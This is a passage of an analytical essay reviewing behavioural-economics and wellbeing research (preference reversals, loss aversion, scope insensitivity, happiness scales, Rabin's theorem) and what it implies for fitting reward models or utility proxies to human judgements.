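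Most of the experiments in the 2010 analysis compared one small selection with one large one, averaging 7 and 34 options. Two sizes aren't enough to show a peak, so Scheibehenne and colleagues looked for one by comparing experiments with larger and smaller selections. They found no sign of one.

In a later field experiment, the online retailer Alibaba sent more than 1.6 million shoppers a follow-up message showing one, two, three or four products. Two worked best, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. This is good evidence of a peak in sales, but a shopper who sees four products and buys nothing may be no worse off.

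The peak also doesn't carry over to other settings. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (*Let Me Think About It*, 2025) gave more than 2,200 people £2.50 each, which they could donate to charity. Both donations and the donors' experience improved when there were more charities to choose from. No single number of options seems to be too many in every setting.

### Raising something that goes with happiness

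Giving people more of a good thing may not make them happier, even when a survey shows happiness rising steadily with it. In a survey of 16,000 Americans, people who had sex more often were happier. Loewenstein, Krishnamurti and colleagues (2015), in *Does Increased Sexual Frequency Enhance Happiness?*, tested whether having more sex made people happier. They recruited 64 married couples aged 35 to 65, asked 35 of the couples to double how often they had sex, and gave the other 29 no instructions. Everyone filled in a questionnaire each morning for three months.

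The couples had sex about 40% more often than the comparison group, though they didn't double their frequency. Their mood was about 0.2 standard deviations lower, and they wanted and enjoyed sex less. The comparison couples had been married longer, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in mood was no longer statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the instruction made people unhappy, and none that it made them happier.

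Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether this was another peak, with the couples pushed past their best frequency, and rejected that explanation. If too much sex were the problem, the couples who increased their frequency most should have been the unhappiest, and they weren't. The researchers think the instruction itself made couples less happy by turning something they did for pleasure into a duty. They compare this with fertility treatment, during which couples have sex on a schedule and often enjoy it less.

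They also point out that the original survey could not have settled the question. Suppose each couple already has sex as often as suits them, and couples who like it more are happier in general. Couples who have more sex will then be happier, even though any change in frequency would make every couple worse off. The same could be true of any good whose amount people choose for themselves, including time with friends.

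### Losses of money

Research on losses is mostly about how they compare with gains of the same size. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and that losses weigh more. They called this loss aversion. In a version they published in 1992, the value of gaining or losing an amount *x* is:

v(gain of x) = x^0.88

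v(loss of x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

The curve's slope changes suddenly at zero, which is a mild kind of threshold. A person with these values would refuse an even chance of winning or losing £100.

The estimate that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains came from 25 graduate students. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 papers and found an average of just under 2. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reanalysed the raw data from a smaller set of gambling experiments and found about 1.3. Walasek and Stewart had earlier shown that the estimate depends on the other bets in the experiment. When the possible gains ran up to $40 and the losses to $20, people were loss averse. When both had the same range, loss aversion disappeared, and when the losses had the wider range, it reversed. Most of the evidence supports some loss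 aversion, but no single ratio describes how people weigh losses against gains.

For very large losses, the exponent matters more than the 2.25. An exponent below 1 means that each further pound lost hurts less than the one before. Kahneman and Tversky inferred this from choices such as one between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. Although the gamble loses more on average, 92% of people took it. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the 1979 questions to about 4,000 people in 19 countries and reproduced most of the original results. (None of those questions set a gain against a loss, so this was not a direct test of loss aversion.)

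Bernoulli's logarithmic curve bends the other way, so each pound lost hurts more than the last. The 1979 questions can't show which curve is right for ruinous losses, because the losses were hypothetical and 3,000 Israeli pounds was about a month's income for a typical family.

Kahneman and Tversky expected exceptions to their curve. They suggested that a person's aversion to losses might rise sharply near the loss that would force them to sell their house, and that someone who needed $60,000 to buy a house might value each extra dollar much more near that sum. Like the threshold of Bernoulli's prisoner, these thresholds depend on what the money buys, so they fall at different amounts for different people. Averaging over thousands of people would blur these steps into a smooth slope, so the smooth income curve is weak evidence that individuals have no thresholds.

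### States worse than death

Health economists have measured how people value much worse outcomes. In a time trade-off question, a person compares ten years in poor health with a shorter life in full health. If ten years in some state seems as good to them as six years in full health, that state has a value of 0.6 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

Some states seem so bad that people would rather die at once, and for these the question has to change. In the version used in Britain in the 1990s, people compared immediate death with a ten-year life that started in the bad state and ended with *x* years of full health. If they found the two equally good, the good years exactly made up for the bad ones. Writing *h* for the value of the state:

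(10 − x) × h + x × 1 = 0, so h = −x / (10 − x)

If it takes five years of full health to make up for five years in the state, *h* is −1. If it takes nine and three-quarter years to make up for three months, *h* is −39. One such answer cancels out 39 answers that give a state the highest possible value. Researchers found such numbers unmanageable and commonly replaced the formula with −*x*/10, which can't go below −1. In a newer version of the question, people have ten years of full health to give up before the bad state begins, which again sets the lowest possible value at −1. Researchers therefore chose the floor on this scale, and people's answers went far below it.

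The choice of method also affects how many states count as worse than death. In the British survey from the 1990s, the worst state had a value of −0.59, and more than a third of the 243 possible states were below zero. In a later English survey, which used the newer question and a more detailed list of symptoms, the worst state had a value of −0.29, and only about 5% of states were below zero. Most respondents were also imagining these conditions, and the evidence on disability suggests that people who live with a condition may partly adapt to it.

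There is nevertheless good evidence that many people consider some states of health worse than death, since the result appears with both methods. A longer life is therefore not always better. In 1982 Heather Sutherland and colleagues found that people would accept some very poor states for a limited time but preferred death to staying in them longer. In those states, the preference for length of life is single-peaked, even though most people want a longer life in good health.

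### Things people refuse to trade

Some people say they would not accept certain harms, however large the benefit. Common examples are driving a species to extinction and destroying ancient forest. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called such commitments "protected values" in 1997. People who hold a protected value often say that the amount of harm makes no difference. Their threshold is at zero, so they consider clearing a small patch of forest as wrong as clearing a large one.

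Offering more money can make matters worse. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues described possible peace deals to Israeli settlers and Palestinians. Among people who regarded the land or the right of return as sacred, adding a large payment to the deal increased anger and support for violence. An apology or another symbolic concession from the other side reduced both. A proxy that converted everything into money would rate the deal with the payment as better, even though it made these people angrier.

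People who refuse to trade off a harm don't necessarily give it infinite negative value. Someone who gave the loss of a species infinite weight would spend all they had to make it slightly less likely, and hardly anyone does. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that many people relaxed their refusal when the harm was small or unlikely, or after they had thought of cases in which refusing would have very bad consequences. Protected values are well documented as refusals to bargain, but we can infer much less from them about how people would rank two disasters if they couldn't avoid both.

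### Do harms mirror benefits?

Of the goods in these studies, experiments have firmly established a peak only for food, and only for one dish at a time. Unproductive or solitary free time may have a small peak. The peak for choice depends on the situation, and social time showed no peak. Grant and Schwartz may still be right that everything becomes harmful in a large enough amount, but nobody has tested most goods in amounts large enough to tell.

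A peak also does little harm when people control how much they get. Diners stop eating when the food stops being pleasant, and shoppers can ignore most of the shelf. A peak could do more harm if someone else set the amount, or if people kept going for reasons other than enjoyment.

People can't stop severe pain when they have had enough of it, as they often can with a good thing. Other evidence also suggests that bad extremes don't mirror good ones. People usually give losses more weight than equal gains, and a few months in a terrible state can outweigh years of full health. More of a good thing can't always offset a bad one. For example, extra income above about $100,000 made little difference among the least happy people.

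The comparison is limited because the health scale stops at full health, so it can't represent a state many times better. Part of the asymmetry may arise because researchers have asked people to imagine extreme suffering far more often than extreme happiness.

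## Are choices and reports stable enough to fit a curve to?

Two British surveys that used different questions produced very different counts of how many health states are worse than death. The gap might mean only that people's preferences are hard to measure, or it might mean that people had no settled preference about such states and formed one in response to the question. Psychologists have tried to tell these possibilities apart with much simpler choices, where the stakes are a few dollars and everyone understands the options.

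### Two bets, two answers

A preference reversal happens when a person ranks one option higher under one way of asking and lower under another, although the options haven't changed. The classic demonstration comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). It used pairs of bets like this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
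- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and asked which they would rather play. In one pair, both bets were worth just under $4 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students asked more for the long shot every time they had picked the safe bet.

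The table shows how the answers to six of these pairs divided.

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Picked the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

If the students had been careless, we'd expect reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked this with a simple model in which a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, the same in both tasks, and sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident. Under this model, the four shares in the table give a *p*(1 − *p*) of about 0.295. But *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25, so random mistakes of this kind could not have produced the answers.

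They proposed that people use different methods for the two tasks. To name a price, a person starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually not far enough. Adjusting too little hardly affects the price of the safe bet, which needs little adjustment, but it inflates the price of the long shot. When people choose between the bets, they have no obvious number to start from, so they compare the bets feature by feature.

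A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this account. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses strongly affected choices but had no effect on which bet people priced higher.

Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

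### Trying to remove the reversal

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that their field could safely ignore this result. They suspected that people had not thought hard enough because little was at stake, so they paid some participants according to their decisions and gave others a flat fee. When participants on the flat fee chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time. Among those paid according to their decisions, the figure was 70%.

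Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause of these reversals in 1990. They asked people to price two bets, choose between them, and choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Suppose someone picks the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6, and the cash is $5. If they prefer the $5 to the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot relative to their choices. If they prefer the long shot to the $5, and the $5 to the safe bet, their choices are circular and no utility function can represent them. About two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone, and only about a tenth came from circular choices.

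People's answers also vary from one occasion to the next, so a single choice may not show what they usually prefer. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, dealt with this by asking the same questions many times. They presented 184 people with two bets, an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose eight times between the two bets, and repeatedly between each bet and sums of cash from £4 to £11. The researchers used the choices between bets and cash to estimate the sum each person found as attractive as each bet. They also asked people to state that sum directly, four times for each bet, by moving a slider. The average values were as follows.

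| How the researchers measured the value | 80% chance of £12 | 25% chance of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices against cash | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Direct statements | £8.87 | £18.32 |

Only 13 of the 184 people showed a reversal when their values came from repeated choices, compared with 118 when they stated their values directly. Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, but still picked the safer bet all eight times.

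People who stated a high value for one long shot also tended to do so for another, with a correlation of 0.915. But the gap between a person's stated values for the two bets had almost no correlation with the gap between the values inferred from their choices (0.005). Each method gave fairly consistent answers, but the two sets disagreed. Loomes and Pogrebna declined to say which showed people's true preferences.

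Some of the reversals seem to involve options that people value almost equally. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that people took longer over choices that contradicted the prices they gave. The researchers attributed their results to a combination of imprecise preferences and overpricing.

### Judging things alone or side by side

People's rankings can also change when the task stays the same but the number of options they see changes. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 compared with $19. Among people who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller dictionary, at $24 compared with $20.

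Hsee's explanation was that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a cover is torn. In another of his experiments, this difficulty led people to offer less for a larger set of crockery. People who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces offered $33 for it. People who saw only a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones offered $23. When people saw the two sets together, they offered slightly more for the larger one.

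The effect has held up well. Hsee found that people think a friend more generous for giving an expensive scarf than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. In 2018 a large international project led by Richard Klein replicated this finding with thousands of people, and the effect was about as large as in the original. In experiments on buying decisions, Müller also found that people ranked products differently when they judged them one at a time than when they compared them side by side.

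This matters for reward models because developers often train them on side-by-side comparisons of two answers, while a user normally sees only one. An evaluator may prefer the longer answer because the difference in length is obvious, but a user who sees either answer alone might not notice its length. Star ratings have the reverse problem. People usually rate one thing at a time, so they may give little weight to a feature that a system could increase enormously, such as a quantity with no familiar scale.

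### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to cover ponds of waste oil where birds drown. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this neglect of quantity scope insensitivity.

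Kahneman and others have proposed that people pictured something like a single bird soaked in oil and offered an amount based on how the picture made them feel. The picture is the same for any number of birds. This explanation is more likely than the conclusion a researcher would draw from fitting a curve to these answers, which is that the value of saving birds levels off at or before 2,000. If people did answer this way, the flat line reflects how they chose an amount and gives little evidence about satiation.

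Economists have disputed how general the result is, partly because courts can use such surveys to set damages for pollution. Exxon paid for the bird survey after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Richard Carson, who worked on the state of Alaska's survey of the damage, reviewed the wider literature in 1997 and found that people usually offered more for larger benefits. He also criticised the bird survey's wording. It described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so people who noticed the percentages had reason to think the benefits were similar.

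Carson's evidence suggests that complete insensitivity is unusual, but it doesn't show that people's offers rise by the right amount. The right amount is hard to define, because someone whose first payment used up their spare money can't pay a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds.

### Remembered pain

People can neglect how long an experience lasted in the same way. In 1993 Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, while the researchers slowly warmed the water to 15°C, still unpleasant but less so. When the men chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

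The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more, but it ended better. People judge a past episode largely by its worst moment and its end. They give little weight to its length, which researchers call duration neglect.

Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested this in a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, published in 2003. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9, and were somewhat more likely to come back for another one.

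In a 2022 meta-analysis, Balca Alaybek and colleagues found that an experience's length had little relation to how people later rated it. They also found that people's average feeling during the experience predicted the rating about as well as the peak and the end did. The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that people rate an experience by its peak and end alone.

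A proxy trained on such memories could reward a system for adding mild pain to the end of severe pain. It would also be a poor guide to very long episodes, because the ratings would hardly distinguish an hour of suffering from a day. People do consider duration when a question states it clearly. In time trade-off questions, for example, they give up years of life to avoid poor health.

### A utility curve that depends on the questions

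Even if people always chose between pairs of bets, the curve that researchers recover from their choices might depend on which pairs they saw. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, predicted this from a theory called decision by sampling. According to the theory, people have no internal scale for money. They compare an amount with other amounts that come to mind, and its value is the share of them that it beats:

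value of *x* = (number of sampled amounts that *x* beats) / (number of sampled amounts)

£200 is larger than four of the five amounts £10, £20, £50, £100 and £500, but larger than only two of the five amounts £0, £100, £300, £400 and £500.

The theory would explain diminishing returns without satiation. Most amounts people come across are small, so going from £100 to £200 passes many of them, while going from £900 to £1,000 passes few. Any amount larger than everything a person has in mind would have a value of 1, so £10 billion would be worth no more than £10 million to someone thinking only of smaller sums. Their choices would look like those of someone with bounded utility, but the limit would come from their experience and would move as soon as they thought of larger amounts.

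To test the theory, Stewart and colleagues gave 41 students 150 choices between bets, with prizes from £10 to £500 (the real stakes were up to £5). For one group, most of the prizes were small: £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500. For the other, most were large: £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. The researchers then fitted a utility curve to each group's choices, setting the utility of £500 at 1. The first group's curve showed diminishing returns, and the second group's curve bent the other way, as if each extra pound were worth more than the last. According to the curves, £200 was worth more to the first group than £310 was to the second.

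The lowest and highest prizes were the same in both groups, but the amounts between them were spread out differently. Other experiments have changed the range itself. Stewart and colleagues describe one by Ivo Vlaev and others, in which people named prices they would pay to avoid electric shocks. When the researchers doubled the range of possible prices, people offered twice as much to avoid the same shocks.

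The result about utility curves has since become much harder to interpret. Neil Stewart and six other researchers, some with competing theories, tested it again in 14 new experiments, reported in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* (Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, 2019). The fitted curves again changed with the amounts on offer, but they also changed in experiments where decision by sampling predicted no effect. When the researchers compared people's choices directly, without fitting a model, they found no sign of the change.

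They then simulated people with fixed preferences and some randomness in their choices, and fitted curves to the simulated data. A fitted model that was slightly wrong about how people choose could produce the same kind of result. If a model makes the wrong assumption about people's mistakes, it may fit the data best by bending the utility curve, and how far it bends can depend on which questions the researcher asked. The students' preferences may therefore have been the same in both groups.

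That supports the idea that people have stable preferences more than it helps anyone measure them. If a developer fits a proxy using a slightly wrong model of choice, the shape of the curve could come partly from the questions, even if the people who answered them were perfectly consistent.

In an older experiment, Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) varied both the set of bets people saw and the way they judged them. Changing the set altered the distances between people's judgements but hardly affected how they ranked the bets. Asking for prices instead of ratings did change the ranking. Under some conditions, the same utilities could explain both the prices and the ratings if people combined those utilities with the odds differently in each case. But researchers need the distances to tell a straight line from a logarithm, or a logarithm from a curve that reaches a ceiling.

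### From a feeling to a number

Surveys of wellbeing don't use bets or prices, but they require people to turn a feeling into a number. The rule a person uses to do this is called the reporting function. Nobody can observe it directly, because the number is usually the only evidence about the feeling.

Kaiser and Oswald raised this problem in their comment on the experiment in which donors gave people $10,000. The finding that recipients in poorer countries gained three times as much happiness as those in richer ones rests on the assumption that a one-point increase represents the same gain in happiness anywhere on the scale. If the two groups started from different places on the scale, the comparison depends on whether going from 4 to 5 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Kaiser and Oswald thought the finding was probably right, but called the general problem fundamental and unsolved.

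Whether wellbeing reports show diminishing or increasing returns to income can depend on how much wellbeing each point on the scale represents. Suppose people on $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000 all use the scale in the same way and report 4, 6 and 7. If the points are equally far apart, the first extra $20,000 adds twice as much wellbeing as the second, so returns diminish. Suppose instead that each point stands for twice as much wellbeing as the one below it. The three groups then have 16, 64 and 128 units, so returns increase, with the first extra $20,000 adding 48 units and the second adding 64.

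Changing the distances between the points can't make the group with the most income less happy than the others in this example, because everyone within a group gave the same answer, but it can change the ranking when answers vary. Suppose two people in one group both answer 5, while two in another answer 2 and 7. The first group's average is higher, at 5 compared with 4.5. If each point is worth double the last, the averages become 32 and 66, and the second group is happier. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that the possibility of such reversals undermines much of the research on happiness.

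Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of research, including the Easterlin paradox and adaptation to disability. In every one, they could reverse the standard results by transforming the scale in ways they considered plausible. They also tested the assumption that different groups use the same reporting function, and consistently rejected it. For instance, someone who becomes richer might start to use the numbers differently, so reporting a life satisfaction of 7 both before and after could hide a real improvement.

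Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many results are safer than this suggests. They proposed comparing the share of each group that answers 5 or more, then 6 or more, and so on for every cutoff on the scale. If one group has the larger share at every cutoff, its average stays higher whatever distances we put between the numbers. If the group with the larger share changes from one cutoff to another, a reversal is possible, but it may need very uneven distances. The four-person example reverses easily, because each step above 5 only has to be worth more than one and a half times as much as each step below it. Using German survey data, Kaiser and Vendrik found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard influences on life satisfaction that they examined.

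Much of the disagreement is about how much happiness can vary among people who give the same answer. The check treats them as equally happy. Bond and Lang allow "very happy" to cover both moderately happy people and vastly happier ones, and a few of the vastly happier people could then determine which group has the higher average. This is hard to rule out using the answers alone, so researchers have looked for other evidence.

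Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used response times to get some information about differences between people who give the same answer. Someone who is far above the dividing line between two answers should choose faster than someone close to it. Liu and Netzer's 2023 results contradicted the usual statistical assumptions in some cases but broadly supported the conclusions that researchers had drawn from them. Andrew Oswald had earlier asked people to rate their height, which he could measure, and their ratings rose with their actual height in roughly a straight line. This is encouraging, but people can compare their heights much more easily than their happiness.

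*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), by Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur, reanalyses a large set of published economics studies, including estimates of the effects of income and unemployment. The wellbeing questions in these studies offered anywhere from 3 to 100 possible answers. Reanalysing many studies is a better way to judge the problem than arguing about whether some transformation could reverse a result, because the answer can differ from one study to another.

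The uncertainty affects some claims about the shape of wellbeing more than others. If the whole range of answers improves with income, then wellbeing rises with income under any reporting function that people share. If answers get worse at every dividing line beyond some income, no relabelling can remove the decline. The claim that each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing is more fragile, because it depends on the distances between the numbers on the scale.

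Very high wellbeing is particularly hard to measure. The ladder question defines its top step as the best possible life for the person answering, so nobody can report anything better. If a person's life became a hundred times better than they had thought possible, they could only answer 10, or change their idea of the best possible life and answer something lower. Reports on such a scale must level off eventually, even if wellbeing keeps rising. The plateau in the Gallup data on feelings came from a milder form of this problem.

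### Noise and construction

People's answers might be inconsistent because they have stable preferences or feelings but report them with random error, or noise. Or people might construct an answer when asked, so that a different question produces a different preference.

Noise is the easier problem for someone training a proxy, since errors tend to cancel out over many judgments, but only if the model treats them correctly. Suppose people choose between two answers according to the formula that reward models commonly use, except that 5% of the time they aren't paying attention and pick at random. A developer who doesn't allow for these lapses would infer the following.

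| True gap in utility | How often people pick the better option | Gap the developer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.2% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 97.5% | 3.7 |
| 50 | 97.5% | 3.7 |

The inferred gap levels off at 3.7 however large the true gap is, so direct comparisons between ordinary and very good outcomes would make utility look bounded even when it isn't. A million more comparisons would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. A developer could correct it by estimating how often people answer at random, although very large gaps would still be hard to tell apart.

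If people construct their preferences, there may be no single underlying curve for a developer to find. Collecting more answers of the same kind would only give a better estimate of how people respond to that kind of question. In the experiment by Loomes and Pogrebna, a proxy trained on stated values would rank the long shot first for 156 of the 184 people, while one trained on straight choices would usually rank the safer bet first. Both could predict new answers of their own kind well, so a developer who tested a proxy only on the kind of data that trained it would not notice the conflict.

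Optimization would then make the difference larger. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that bigger prizes raised the prices people put on long shots, while bigger losses did not noticeably affect which bet got the higher price. A system designing bets to get the highest stated price would tend to offer enormous prizes at poor odds and do little to limit the losses. People choosing between those bets and ordinary ones might well pick the ordinary ones.

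The evidence on bets supports a mixture of noise and construction. People's straight choices were mostly consistent once Loomes and Pogrebna allowed for noise, so we shouldn't conclude that people have no preferences. But noise can't explain why the same people stated such different values. There is less evidence for amounts far outside anyone's experience, but the British study of imaginary lottery prizes suggests the same mixture, since clear preferences between enormous fortunes didn't show up in single ratings.

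Some people change their answers when they see that the answers conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had shown reversals while playing for real money. They published one interview transcript, from a student who had chosen the safe bet three times out of three but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and then buy the safe bet from him for 400. He would have lost 150 points and would hold no bet, and the other person could start again. Of the 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about a scheme like this, and two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

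Practice can help too. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals in 1996, partly by having people trade the bets repeatedly in a market where they could see the results of their decisions. People can't get that kind of practice with a lifespan of 500 years or a fortune of £100 billion.

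## Can a curve fitted to ordinary choices be extended to extreme ones?

A researcher who wants to put a value on a fortune that nobody has experienced has to extend a curve fitted to ordinary amounts. This would be risky even if people's answers were stable, because curves that nearly coincide across the ordinary range can be far apart beyond it.

### Two income curves

In the American phone data, happiness rose with the logarithm of income. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated a curve that bends slightly more. They used six surveys, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and assumed that utility depends on household income *y* like this:

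u(y) = (y^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ)

The number ρ sets how fast marginal utility falls as income rises. If one person has ten times another's income, an extra dollar adds 10^ρ times as much utility for the poorer person. When ρ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm and the extra dollar adds ten times as much. Layard and his co-authors' best estimate of ρ was 1.26, which means the extra dollar adds about 18 times as much. Utility has an upper limit only if ρ is above 1, even slightly.

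To compare the two curves, we can scale both so that happiness rises by five points out of 100 between $15,000 and $250,000, as it did in the phone data.

| Household income | Logarithm | Curve with ρ = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $61,000 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| $250,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $1 million | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| $100 million | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| $1 billion | 19.7 | 9.1 |

Between $15,000 and $250,000, the curves differ by less than half a point. At $1 billion, the logarithm gives more than twice as much happiness as the other curve, which cannot exceed about 9.6 points. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds 1.2 points on the logarithm and 0.09 on the other curve.

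A large survey can sometimes detect a difference of half a point. If ρ were 1.26, each doubling of income would add about 30% less happiness above $80,000 than below it. Killingsworth found almost no difference, so his data fit the logarithm better. The six surveys, which asked people about their happiness or life satisfaction overall, fit the curve with ρ = 1.26 better.

The estimate of ρ is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for all six surveys together runs from 1.16 to 1.37, which puts the upper limit on happiness from 13.8 points down to 7.7. For the American survey alone, the interval runs from 0.91 to 1.48, so those data can't show whether there is a limit. At $61,000, the low and high ends of that interval give 2.3 and 3.3 points, but at $1 billion they give 29.8 and 6.7.

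These ranges assume that the formula is right. Layard and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure the curvature without assuming some formula, and they left the top and bottom 5% of incomes out of the fit. They also tried a formula with both the logarithm of income and the square of that logarithm, to test whether the logarithm alone curved enough. Taken literally, this formula implies that happiness would start to fall at about seven times the average income in the European Social Survey and at about 150 times in the American survey. These peaks are not credible, but the same European answers fit both a curve that approaches a limit and one that turns down.

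### Rabin's theorem

Economists usually measure utility from choices between bets, which can be just as misleading about large amounts. Many people would refuse a coin toss that would either lose them $100 or win them $110. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that, under the standard theory, anyone who would refuse this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

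Expected utility, the standard theory here, holds that a person works out the utility of each amount of wealth they might end up with, weights each by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. The proof also assumes that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as a person gets richer.

Let *r* be the utility of the person's last $100. Since they refuse the bet, another $110 is worth at most *r* to them. They would also refuse after becoming $110 richer, so the next $110 is worth at most as much as the $100 just before it. That $100 is the later and less valuable part of the first $110, so it is worth at most 10/11 of it. Each further $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before, and even an infinite fortune is worth at most:

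r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r

Losses add up faster. Losing a second $100 costs at least *r*, because a poorer person's dollars are worth at least as much. After losing $200, the person would still refuse the bet, so another $100 is worth at least as much to them as regaining $110. On average, those 110 dollars are worth at least as much as the first hundred they lost, so the third $100 costs at least 1.1*r*. The cost of each further $100 rises by at least 10% with every $200 lost, and losing $1,000 costs at least:

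2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2r

No prize is worth more than 11*r*, so the person has to refuse.

If someone refuses one small bet, their whole utility curve must level off almost immediately. Cox and Sadiraj show in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2006) that with every additional $210, marginal utility must fall to at most 10/11 of its previous level. If that person were $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than 1/13,000 as much to them. On Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, an extra dollar is worth only 17% less at $121,000 than at $100,000.

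### Replies to Rabin

One reply is that hardly anyone would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse it only if they had less than $1,100, and someone with ρ = 1.26 only if they had less than about $1,400. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, argued that the absurd results appear only if people are more averse to risk than the evidence suggests.

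However, Rabin's argument doesn't require refusals at every level of wealth. He showed that someone who refused the small bet at all levels up to $300,000 would, with $290,000, also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $2,000 or gain $12 million. There is also some direct evidence of refusals over a wide range. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which James Cox and others offered 41 German students sums from €3,000 to €110,000, with a small chance of real payment. At each of the six sums, most students preferred the sum for certain to a 50-50 chance of €100 less or €110 more. But these were prizes, and the students may have treated each one as a new starting point instead of adding it to their own wealth.

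Cox and Sadiraj objected that the theorem applies only when utility depends on total wealth. Expected utility can also apply to gains and losses, and they gave an example of a person with this kind of utility who refuses to risk $100 to gain $110, however rich they are, but will risk $1,680 to gain $3,412. They also showed that similar caution in choices between bets with only gains would be a problem for many other theories, including Kahneman and Tversky's. Loss aversion could not explain that caution, because the bets would involve no losses.

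Rabin himself thought loss aversion was the main reason people refuse the original bet, and Bleichrodt's team found evidence for this. Of 77 students in Rotterdam, 88% refused a 50-50 bet to lose €10 or gain €11. The researchers then described one choice in two ways, with odds close to even:

- The student receives €11, then chooses between keeping it and a bet to lose €10 or gain €11.
- The student receives €1, then chooses between another €10 for certain and a bet that pays €21 or nothing.

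In both versions, the safe option leaves the student with €11 and the bet leaves them with €22 or €1. Yet 78% refused the bet when it included a loss, compared with 62% when it didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and most students were cautious either way. The researchers also measured the students' utility for these amounts and found that it rose in a straight line. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that diminishing returns played no part in the refusals.

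Another explanation is that people judge a small bet as if it were the only risk they faced, though their wages, rents and house prices are uncertain too. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues proved in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2023) that with enough of this background risk, a small favourable bet can raise a person's chance of ending up above any given level of wealth. Someone who took their other risks into account would then have no reason to refuse the bet.

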